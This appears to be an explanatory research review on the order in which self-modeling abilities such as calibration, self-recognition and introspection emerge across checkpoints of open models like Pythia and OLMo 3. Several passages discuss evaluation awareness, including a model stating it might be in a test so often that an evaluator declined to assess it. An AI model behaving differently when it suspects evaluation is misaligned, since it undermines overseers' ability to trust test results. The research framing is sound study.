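# The order in which self-modeling abilities appear during language model training

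## What is being put in order, and what a fixed order would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Self-modeling abilities are those that require information about the model itself, such as estimating how likely its answer is to be right, judging whether it can solve a given problem, recognizing whether it wrote a paragraph, and predicting what it would do in some situation. A network has none of these abilities at the start of training, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are still random. A finished assistant has some of them to some degree, so they must appear during training, though not necessarily at the same time. Several developers of open models publish copies of the weights from many points of a training run, so researchers can look for the point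 at which each ability appeared.

### The stages of a training run

Training starts with pretraining, which produces the base model. An algorithm goes through a large collection of documents and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the base model to an author. To continue a story about a man who is supposed to recommend a colleague for a job he also wants, it needs some model of what the man believes and wants.

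Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example responses written by people or other models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses, learning to favor the chosen one over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it produces its own answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the ones that passed more likely.

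*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run from end to end. The Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and a long-document stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens. SFT, DPO and RLVR followed. The developers saved the weights repeatedly during training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and researchers can load and test it like any finished model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced thousands of checkpoints for the institute's previous model family. A published set of checkpoints, usually released with the training data, is called a checkpoint suite.

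The training stages overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so an Olmo 3 base model has already trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text.

Unlike an assistant, a base model responds to a question by continuing the document. After a bare question, the most likely continuation might be an answer, but it might also be the next exam question or a forum user's complaint that the question was asked recently. To get an answer, researchers either format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's turn, or supply the start of a sentence, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) did with "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The "I" in the continuation then refers to whatever character the text suggests. Post-training narrows this down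 to one character. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, argues that if a post-trained model has a self at all, it is the Assistant. Before post-training, it is not obvious whom "you" refers to in a question about the self.

Pretraining gives some reason to expect calibration to appear early and self-recognition late. It rewards calibration directly, because when several continuations are plausible, the model's error is lowest when it spreads its probability over them in the right proportions. Nothing in pretraining rewards a model for recognizing its own output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that the model never sees the consequences of what it produces, since the next token always comes from the document.

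### The abilities

Calibrated uncertainty means that a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The confidence can be implicit, as the probability the model assigns to an answer, or verbalized, as a statement in words or numbers. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of tests, uses verbalized confidence. The model answers an exam question, then fills in "Your Confidence?" on a scale from 0 to 100%.

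Knowledge of one's own knowledge and skills is the ability to tell the questions one can answer from those one can't. One question from the same collection is "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" A yes counts as correct if the model's answer was right, and a no if it was wrong. This ability differs from calibration. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which questions it can answer. Researchers can also ask before the model tries to answer. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave models the definition of a word and asked how sure they were, from 0 to 100, that they could pick the word out of four options.

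The self/other distinction, or self-recognition, means treating or labeling one's own text differently from text by others. Asking a model "Did you write this?" tests labeling directly. A model might also treat its own text differently without being asked about authorship, for example by continuing it with more certainty than another model's text.

The last ability is predicting or reporting one's own behavior and internal states. In self-prediction the model answers a question about what it would do in a situation without being in it, for instance: what would be the second word of your reply to this prompt? Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, give a general definition. They write the model as a policy π(a|s), the probability of the next word *a* after the text *s*, and call a model *f*-introspective if it can directly and accurately compute *f*(π(a|s), s) for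 some function *f*. "The second word of the output" is one such function. "Directly" matters here. The test forbids reasoning in writing, because a model that first writes out its reply can simply read off the second word. For internal states, *f* also takes the weights θ as an input, and the question concerns what happens inside the network, such as: has someone just altered your activations? (Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text.)

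### Information, use and report

Saying that a model "has" one of these abilities can mean that the relevant information is present in its activations, that the information affects what the model does, or that the model can report it when asked.

To test for presence, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, stresses that probes find correlations, which may have no function in the network. Evidence of use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the output changes. Evidence of report requires the model to answer a question about the property correctly.

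Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made all three measurements for one property, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. They found a direction by taking the average difference between a model's activations on prompts that mention a real user and on otherwise similar prompts that mention an AI evaluator. They measured how well this direction separates real conversations from benchmark questions, how often the model's output mentions a test, and how pushing the activations along the direction changes the output. In the Olmo 3 models, the three measurements did not change together. The separation improved at SFT and then leveled off, while the effect of pushing grew at every later stage.

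Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, offers a useful model of such gaps, adapted from the psychology of judgment, with two lenses in series. The first encodes a text into an internal representation, and the second reads that representation out into an answer. A wrong answer can come from a fault in either, and training can change one while barely affecting the other. Three findings suggest that the readout is a separate process. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that models encode whether a mathematical problem is solvable separately from what they will state about its solvability. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, signals computed from the model separated failures from successes, while its stated confidence was no better than chance. G. and Lindsey compared implicit recognition of a model's own output with explicit reports of it and found that the two use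 different mechanisms.

Only part of the order is logically necessary. Information has to be present in a model before the model can use or report it, although a simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. Use and report could develop in either order. If researchers date calibration with a probe and self-recognition with a plain question, calibration will tend to look earlier even if the two developed side by side. The date of an ability therefore means little without its elicitation, the method used to bring it out.

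### Privileged access

Other people have to watch or ask to find out that someone is hungry, but the hungry person knows it directly. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to extend the idea to language models, where privileged access means knowledge about a model that the model has and an equally informed outsider lacks.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to define introspection. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a "lightweight" definition: the model describes one of its internal states accurately, and a causal process links the state to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with a counterexample. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and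 shows them the reading when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and the fever did cause the answer, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues instead require the process to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, nothing would count as privileged, because an outsider with unlimited computing power and a copy of the weights could find out anything about the model.

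The stricter definition seems the right one for dating, because a model can describe itself correctly in several ways that need no privileged access. A model asked whether its sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random its word choices are) is high or low can judge from how random the sentence it just produced looks, as any reader could. The answer may also be predictable from the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers that saw only the input did as well. Or the training data may contain the answer. If a developer's SFT examples state that the assistant cannot browse the web, the model can learn this as it learns any other fact. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) excludes this last case by reserving introspection for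 knowledge that is neither in the training data nor inferable from it.

The most important route to self-prediction is general knowledge of AI assistants. A model that knows how assistants behave may be able to estimate how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, control for this by asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and for the models they tested, the generic answers predicted behavior at least as well as the models' answers about themselves. So a model may first describe itself correctly at a given checkpoint only because its training data had covered AI assistants well enough by then. To find when privileged access appears, one has to give an outsider the same information at every checkpoint and look for the first one where the model predicts its own behavior better than the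 outsider does. There may be no such checkpoint. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

The other abilities are still real. A self-modeling ability requires information about the model, but an outsider may well have it too. For example, a model can be well calibrated because it picks up on how hard a question is, which anyone can see.

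### What "fixed order" can mean

The onset of ability A in model m, written t_A(m), is the first checkpoint at which A passes a threshold the researcher set beforehand. The claim that abilities appear in a fixed order can then mean at least three different things.

A fixed order can mean that the ranking is the same in every model, so if ability A appears before ability B in one, it does so in all. A single pair that clearly swaps places between two models would refute this. Few regularities in machine learning are that strict, so a statistical version is more realistic. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hypothesize only that the rankings of any two models correlate more than expected by chance. Correlations near zero would refute that. They found an average correlation of 0.81 for 91 simple tasks such as copying, translation and arithmetic, but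 none of the tasks tested a self-modeling ability.

A stronger claim is that one ability is a prerequisite of another. For example, predicting whether one will get a problem right seems to need some information about one's own skills. The claim implies that t_A(m) ≤ t_B(m) in every model that acquires B, so a single checkpoint with B but without A refutes it. But observing the expected order cannot prove the claim, however many models show it. Children start losing their milk teeth before they learn algebra, yet losing teeth is not a prerequisite for algebra. Supporting the claim requires an intervention, such as removing A from a model and checking whether B disappears too.

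Evidence against a fixed order also needs careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues built composite tasks by chaining simple ones (put a verb in its "-ing" form, then write it in capitals), so they knew exactly what the components were. In 22 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged before at least one of its components. The models may have solved those composites without chaining the components, or they may have already learned the components but failed tests that were too hard. Both explanations would also apply to self-modeling abilities, whose components are much less clear.

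The third claim is that an ability arrives at the same training stage in every model, for example always during SFT. A model that acquires the ability during pretraining would refute that example, and so would a model that acquires it without going through SFT. Some models do skip SFT; for example, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model. The third claim is independent of the ranking, because two models could both acquire calibration before self-recognition, one during pretraining and the other during post-training.

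Claims about stages are also the easiest to get wrong. SFT teaches a model to answer questions, so any ability that researchers measure with a plain question will tend to appear at SFT, whatever the activations contained before. Only a test that works both before and after SFT, such as a probe or a text to continue, can show whether the model gained the ability or just learned to answer questions. "Before SFT" can also refer to different kinds of training, since one developer may mix instructions into midtraining and another may not.

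Each claim would give different guidance on when to test a model. If the ranking is stable, the appearance of the earlier ability would signal that it is time to start testing for the later one. If A is a prerequisite for B, there would be no need to test for B while A is absent. If an ability appears at a fixed stage, a developer could schedule the test before training begins. A model asked about its own tendencies before it can report them will produce fluent text that provides no evidence about the model. If testing starts too late, the model may recognize the test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it might be in a test.

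## Choosing models with saved checkpoints

To find out when an ability appeared, researchers need checkpoints from before and after that point. Most developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints, even if they let anyone download the finished model. A few projects do, but they differ in ways that limit what researchers can learn from each.

### The open suites

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite specifically for studying training. It includes models of eight sizes, from 70 million (70M) to 12 billion (12B) parameters, or network weights. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps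 until the end. Each step is one update of the weights, made after 2.1 million tokens.

The developers also published software that reconstructs every batch, so researchers can look up which text a model was trained on between two checkpoints. Researchers can also change the data and retrain part of the run. When the developers did this, making most pronouns feminine in the last 7% or 21% of training, measured gender bias fell. The same method could test whether one self-modeling ability is a prerequisite for another. Researchers would remove the text that seems to produce the first ability and check whether the second still appears.

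Pythia models have no post-training, and their training data, the Pile, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They could learn very little about how AI assistants behave, which makes them a poor choice for studying self-description, though not for studying calibration.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training of five small models, from 14M to 410M parameters, nine more times each. Every run had a new random seed, which sets the initial weights and the composition of the batches. With ten runs per size, one can see whether an order of arrival survives a change of seed. But these models are weak. On four of the eight benchmarks in the study, all of them did no better than chance, so some self-modeling abilities may never appear in them.

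The OLMo models are larger, train for longer and include post-training. According to the *OLMo 2* page from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the 7B and 13B models were trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32B on up to 6 trillion. There is also a 1B model. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from every stage. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from the 7B model, including steps 0 and 1,000 and every thousandth step near the end of pretraining. Outside Ai2, the best option for post-training is Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. Laubrock used checkpoints from four post-training stages of Apertus 1.5.

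| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining checkpoints | Post-training checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 300B | 154 per model; every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens), denser at the start | None | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, five sizes, ten runs each | 300B | As for Pythia | None | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Up to 5T (7B, 13B) or 6T (32B) | Irregular; for the start of the 1B run, every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | 7B: SFT, DPO, RLVR | Ai2; Laubrock |
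| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T (7B), 5.5T (32B) | Step 0, then as close as 1,000 steps (4.2B tokens for the 7B) | SFT, DPO, RLVR; also RLVR straight from the base model | Ettinger and colleagues; Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15T | At least the ends of phases, at 12T, 13.5T and 15T | Version 1.5, 8B: SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment stage | Ettinger and colleagues; Laubrock |

Other releases are useful mainly as additional pretraining runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran their benchmarks on Stanford's Marin 8B after 11.1, 12.4 and 12.7 trillion tokens, and on Marin 32B after 5.4 and 6.5 trillion. The open-model project LLM360 released Amber and Crystal, two 7B models, and later the 70B K2-V2, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) mentions an earlier study that trained probes on 360 checkpoints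 of Amber.

### Steps, tokens and stages

Developers usually label checkpoints by step, but the number of tokens per step differs between models. Step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia, about 4.2 billion in OLMo 3 7B and about 8.4 billion in OLMo 3 32B. The number can also change within one model. OLMo 3 7B used half as many tokens per step in midtraining as in pretraining, taking about 47,600 steps of 2.1 million tokens to cover 100 billion. The step count also restarts at each stage, so the OLMo 3 7B base model has three different checkpoints called "step 1,000". Some OLMo 2 7B checkpoint names don't include the stage, which led a user to ask Ai2 for clarification (Neelectric, in *Stage clarifications*).

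Tokens are a better axis for comparing pretraining runs, though checkpoints with equal token counts are not necessarily equivalent. During a run, developers lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. At 300 billion tokens, a Pythia model has finished this process and settled, while OLMo 3 7B is only 5% of the way through pretraining and still changing rapidly. *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead places checkpoints by the share of the learning-rate schedule they have completed. Both this share and the token count are worth reporting.

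The difference in length between the suites can also mislead researchers. An ability that takes a trillion tokens to develop would be missing from every Pythia checkpoint. A researcher who then found it in a post-trained OLMo model might conclude that it needs post-training, when it only needs more pretraining. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found a late change when they compared the internal vectors for words at each checkpoint with those at the last one. The vectors settled after roughly 100 billion tokens in Pythia but only around 2 trillion in OLMo 3, long after a Pythia run would have ended. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, since a longer run gives the vectors more time to keep moving toward their final values.

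A token axis isn't useful for comparing checkpoints across training stages. Midtraining accounts for less than 2% of the tokens used to train the OLMo 3 7B base model, but the model's average math score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage. The entire Instruct SFT stage used about 3.4 billion tokens, which is less than the gap between two neighboring pretraining checkpoints. In RLVR, the model trains on text it has just generated, so RLVR tokens are not comparable to tokens of web text. A sensible plot uses a token axis for pretraining and gives each later stage its own panel.

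### Spacing the checkpoints

Many changes happen early in training. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo 2 1B to separate pairs of sentences that differed in one respect. The probes first succeeded at step 1,000 for morally loaded words, 2,000 for positive versus negative sentiment, 5,000 for moral meaning that depends on a combination of words, and 6,000 for grammar. The last two are too close to rank, because the step for moral meaning from word combinations ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on the random seed.

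With a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps, all four would have had the same date. The original run of this model was saved roughly that often. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a rerun from the same initial weights, saved every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. It has only four checkpoints in common with the original, at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Training on this hardware and software is not fully deterministic, so an onset in the rerun may fall slightly earlier or later in the original.

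OLMo 3 has a similar gap, since the first trained 7B checkpoint comes after 4.2 billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models start to favor correct word forms ("I love books" over "I love book") within the first 100 million. The gap probably matters less for self-modeling abilities. In the PolyPythias runs, answers to benchmark questions were essentially random until about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and a model that cannot answer questions has little knowledge that it could describe correctly or incorrectly.

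When testing is expensive, the best plan is to start with checkpoints spaced at a constant ratio, such as one at every fourfold increase in training tokens. If an ability is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, a second round can test the checkpoints in between.

### One large model or several small ones

The checkpoints of one run are not independent, because each develops from the one before. An unusual event early in training can affect every later checkpoint. The 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model give a detailed picture of one run, but they count as only one observation of the order in which abilities appear. The eight model sizes are not fully independent observations either, because they share a data order, and a particular stretch of data could trigger the same change in all of them at the same step.

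van der Wal and colleagues show how far a single run can mislead. Two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in their training error and ended with unusual accuracy. Even the normal runs differed more than their scores suggested. The researchers measured how often two runs chose the same answers, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ended up around 0.5, although average accuracy was nearly the same.

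Two models trained on the same data, with the same size and accuracy, still get different questions right. A model trained from a second seed is therefore a very good outsider for tests of privileged access.

No comparable set of runs is available for models big enough to describe themselves well. The closest set that van der Wal and colleagues mention consists of ten 7B runs on 210 billion tokens each, and its checkpoints are not public. Researchers can use PolyPythias to check whether the order in which simpler abilities appear depends on the seed. For more complex abilities, they have to compare single runs from different developers, and those runs also differ in data and design.

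### Prompting a model that has no chat format

Early checkpoints rarely follow instructions, so it is better not to make them write answers. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues instead supply each possible continuation and calculate the probability that the model assigns to it. They include the final period, comparing "book." with "books." after "I love", because "book" alone could be the start of "book clubs". A test of self-knowledge could compare "Yes." and "No." in the same way. Such probabilities also reveal gradual progress that does not show up in accuracy. Ettinger and colleagues use the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, to evaluate models that are still at chance on the ordinary score.

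The prompt should be plain text. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends, and a base model may never have seen them. When Ettinger and colleagues added these tokens to midtraining data, the model inserted them into its answers, and its score on a set of school math problems fell from 49 to 0. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, it scored 46. Ettinger and colleagues settled on simple line breaks, so these are the natural format for the OLMo 3 base model. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should give post-trained checkpoints this plain prompt as well as their usual chat format.

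One could also fine-tune every checkpoint briefly on the test format, but the same amount of fine-tuning could make an ability look stronger at an earlier checkpoint, because later checkpoints may learn less from it. When Kim and colleagues trained checkpoints of the first OLMo models on medical abstracts with invented facts mixed in, the later checkpoints learned those facts less well and forgot more of what they already knew.

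### What changes between post-training stages

If an ability is absent after SFT and present after DPO, it is hard to tell which change caused it, because the data, the training objective and the source of the responses all differ from stage to stage. In OLMo 3 7B Think, the version that reasons in writing before it answers, SFT used about 2.3 million examples, with responses mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DPO used 200,000 pairs, in which the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. RLVR used about 105,000 prompts and the model's own responses, and another language model, rather than a program, graded the open-ended chat.

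The source of the training responses may matter most for self-recognition. RLVR is the first post-training stage in which OLMo 3 Think learns from its own text, so an improvement in self-recognition during RLVR could come from this exposure, regardless of what was rewarded. For self-description, the SFT data contains 290 prompts about the model's identity, so the model learned some of its correct answers about itself directly from that data.

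Separating these causes takes extra training runs. Ettinger and colleagues did this for general capabilities, starting from a model with an average benchmark score of 70.3. Continuing SFT on the preferred responses from the DPO data lowered the score to 64.5, while using DPO to favor the same responses over the weak ones raised it to 72.9. Because the preferred responses were the same in both runs, the difference came from the contrast with worse responses. Running self-modeling tests on pairs of models like these would be much more informative than comparing the official stages.

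Most of the evidence on post-training comes from OLMo 3, and much of the apparent replication uses the same recipe. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) has a new architecture and base model, but its Instruct SFT and DPO data are identical to OLMo 3's. Other groups have rerun parts of OLMo 3's SFT to get more checkpoints. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* has 20, spaced most closely at the start, and cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* covers the first 100 steps at intervals of 25. These reruns can show when something changes during SFT, but not whether a different SFT dataset would have the same effect.

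OLMo 2 used an earlier recipe from the same institute. Apertus 1.5 is a stronger check because it comes from another developer and puts reinforcement learning before DPO. If an ability appears during DPO in both Apertus and OLMo 3, it can't depend on DPO coming directly after SFT.

### Fifteen checkpoints of OLMo 3

For a first pass through a whole training run, OLMo 3 7B Think is a better choice than the 32B models. Ai2 made the 32B base model by merging two midtraining runs, then averaging the weights of the last three checkpoints from the long-document stage. Training never passed through these merged weights, and merging alone can change what a model can do. The 32B models are also missing some checkpoints. For *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, a technical problem left only the last few from reinforcement learning. The 7B model has a single midtraining run, although its final SFT checkpoint is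 a merge of two.

| Stage | Checkpoints | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Step 0 | Control: a score above chance points to a flaw in the test |
| Early pretraining | Steps 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 (4.2B, 17B, 67B and 268B tokens) | Covers early onsets and overlaps with Pythia |
| Later pretraining | Steps 256,000, 1,024,000 and 1,413,814 (1.1T, 4.3T and 5.9T tokens) | Catches abilities that arrive after Pythia's runs end |
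| Midtraining | Step 8,000 and the last step (17B and 100B tokens into the stage) | Shows the effect of instructions and written-out reasoning before SFT |
| Long documents | Step 11,921, the last (50B tokens into the stage) | The base model, from which post-training starts |
| SFT | Final | First checkpoint with a chat format |
| DPO | Final | Training on preferences between other models' responses |
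| RLVR | One from the middle of the run, and the last | Separates a quick change from one that builds up as the model trains on its own answers |

If the first results show that an ability appears between the base model and the end of SFT, the 20 checkpoints of the SFT rerun can narrow down when, and testing OLMo 3 RL-Zero can show whether the ability also arises without SFT. The Instruct version cannot serve as an independent second case, because its SFT started from the Think SFT model.

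## Dating when an ability appears and testing for a common order

Running the same test of an ability at every checkpoint gives a series of scores, which usually rise over training. Researchers date the ability by its onset, the first checkpoint whose score reaches a threshold. They can then rank one model's abilities by onset and check whether other models have the same ranking. Both the threshold and the test method can change the ranking, so researchers should choose both before looking at the results.

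### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 70% correct. A relative threshold is a fraction of the best score that the model ever reaches on the test. Suppose one model has these scores for two abilities:

| Share of training completed | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | .55 | .72 | .78 | .80 |
| Ability B | .60 | .62 | .64 | .65 |

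With an absolute threshold of .70, A arrives at 20% of training and B never arrives. With a relative threshold of 90%, A has to reach .72 (0.9 × .80), which still happens at 20%. But B only has to reach .585, so it arrives at 10% and comes first.

If both tests consist of yes/no questions, a model that knows nothing scores about .50 by guessing, so only the gain above .50 reflects learning. A gains .30 in total and B gains .15. A has made 90% of its gain when it reaches .77, and B when it reaches .635. Both reach those scores at 50% of training. The same scores can therefore put A first, put B first, or produce a tie, depending on the criterion.

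A model crosses an absolute threshold when it can do something well enough to matter, and a relative one when most of the learning is over. The absolute threshold is usually more useful for planning evaluations, but the onset it gives depends on how hard the test is. Liu and colleagues have two tests of pronoun understanding. The easier one asks who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late", and the harder one asks what was too big in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big". A model may well pass the first long before the second, so there is no single date at which it came to understand pronouns.

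A checkpoint that can't do the task can still score high on some self-modeling tests by giving the same answer every time. Li and colleagues score calibration as 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A checkpoint that guesses on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence would score almost 1. On their yes/no test, where a model reports whether it can solve a problem, a checkpoint that gets every problem wrong and always answers "No" would get full marks. Before using such scores to date an ability, researchers should calculate what a constant answer would score at each checkpoint and set the threshold above that.

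Researchers can also calculate the order for a range of thresholds. If ability A appears before ability B at every threshold, the choice of threshold doesn't matter much.

### Gaps, dips and unusable answers

An onset only shows that the ability arrived after the previous checkpoint tested. In the fifteen-checkpoint plan for OLMo 3 7B, an ability first seen at step 1,024,000 could have arrived at any point in the preceding 3.2 trillion tokens. Two abilities with this onset would be tied even if they arrived far apart. A binary search of the 31 intermediate checkpoints finds the onset in five tests, provided the score doesn't fall back below the threshold after first reaching it.

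Having a checkpoint inside each stage also helps. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes tests of nine checkpoints from a five-stage pretraining run, some of them two thirds of the way through a stage. Stage 2 introduced instructions and stage 3 introduced records of AI agents at work. A checkpoint inside a stage lets researchers see whether an ability keeps growing as the model trains on the new data.

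If an ability never reaches the threshold, the correct result is "not by 300 billion tokens", or wherever the run ended, because the ability might have appeared with more training. If ability A appeared during the run and ability B did not, A still came first in that model. If neither appeared, the run provides no information about their order.

Scores can also cross the threshold by luck. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the threshold is 60%. A model that guesses has a 2.8% chance of reaching it at any one checkpoint, and about a 35% chance of reaching it at least once in 15 checkpoints if the results are independent. Requiring two successive checkpoints above the threshold cuts this to about 1%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because neighboring checkpoints often give the same answers. A longer test works better, since a guessing model would almost never get 600 out of 1,000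 questions right.

Some dips are real changes in behavior. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes without another character noticing. The model has to predict where that character will look for the object. Late in pretraining, OLMo 2 13B suddenly got worse at some stories in which the character had seen the move, which should be easier, while it got better at stories in which the character had not. A growing tendency to name the original location would explain both changes. A similar bias can distort self-recognition tests. If a model starts to answer "yes" more often to "Did you write this?", it will do better on its own texts and worse on everyone else's. A test should therefore include equal numbers of both and average the two scores.

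Finally, a model may have an ability but fail to give a usable answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked models for their chance of answering a question correctly and let them write five tokens. They counted any reply without exactly one percentage as invalid. An early checkpoint could fail such a test just because it doesn't follow instructions. Refusals can also hide an ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective tasks, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

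Researchers can catch these failures by reporting the share of usable answers separately and adding control questions in the same format that are not about the model, such as "Did Shakespeare write this?" If a checkpoint fails those too, its failure on "Did you write this?" is weak evidence that it can't recognize its own writing.

### How the elicitation moves the onset

The table lists five common ways to bring out an ability, ordered roughly from least to most demanding for the model. The onset should therefore tend to get later from top to bottom.

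| Elicitation | What the model needs | Effect on the onset | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The information is somewhere in its activations | Earliest | The model may never use the information |
| Answer probabilities | The right answer is more probable than the wrong one | Early | A general preference for "Yes" or "No" |
| Few-shot prompt (a few solved examples before the question) | It can pick up the task from the examples and write an answer | Later, and never before the model can continue patterns | The examples may give away the answer |
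| Light fine-tuning | It can learn the task from a small amount of training | Varies with the amount of training | The training may create the ability |
| Plain question | It understands the question, applies it to itself and answers in a usable form | Latest, often at SFT | Refusals and format failures |

Few-shot prompts can make an ability appear later than it developed, because they also require an unrelated skill, continuing a pattern the model has just seen. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the network components that continue such patterns, called "induction heads", in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In most of the Pythia models they studied, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training. A few-shot test is unlikely to work before that, whatever the model represents internally.

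Heidari and colleagues' results on evaluation awareness show how far elicitation can move an onset. In OLMo 3, a probe on the base models could already distinguish tests from real conversations, but less than 1% of the base models' outputs showed even weak signs of awareness that the model might be in a test. After SFT, this share rose to 3.7% for the 7B model and 3.4% for the 32B model, and the final 32B model reached 6.1%. The onset is therefore in the base model or earlier when measured with the probe, and at SFT when measured by a threshold of 1% of outputs. With a 5% threshold, the onset is at the last stage for the 32B model, and the 7B model has none.

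*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found a similar gap for self-reflection, in which a model stops to reconsider its own reasoning. Pretrained models did this in only about 0.6% of their answers to math problems, although their activations already differed between reflective and non-reflective states.

Fine-tuning results are the hardest to interpret. When Yax and colleagues directly asked ten models how likely they were to be right, the answers barely correlated with actual accuracy (.04). After fine-tuning, the correlation was .73. Part of this gain may come from reading the new estimates with a probe instead of asking for a number. Each run also used 80,000 to 100,000 training examples, so the models may have learned much of the ability during fine-tuning.

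Fine-tuning a model to describe itself may teach it a new ability rather than reveal one it already had. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to describe their own behavior, and the models improved on the behavior they had trained on, but not consistently on questions about their capabilities or about flattering users. If the training had only taught them how to report what they already knew, the gains would probably have been broader. A useful control is to give the same fine-tuning to a checkpoint from very early in training. If the ability appears there as well, it probably comes from the fine-tuning.

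It is best to compare two abilities using the same elicitation method. Even then, different versions of a question can give different results. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that confidence in words, confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and confidence from token probabilities do not measure the same thing. Answer probabilities are a good default because they work in both base and post-trained models and require no extra training.

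### A common order for 91 simple tasks

The best evidence that any abilities appear in a common order comes from Liu and colleagues. They tested ten models from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410M to 13B parameters. For each model, they used about 20 checkpoints covering up to the first trillion tokens of pretraining. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple and 38 were composites. Each prompt included a few solved examples, and only an exact match counted as correct. They defined a task's onset as the first checkpoint with more than 80% of answers correct.

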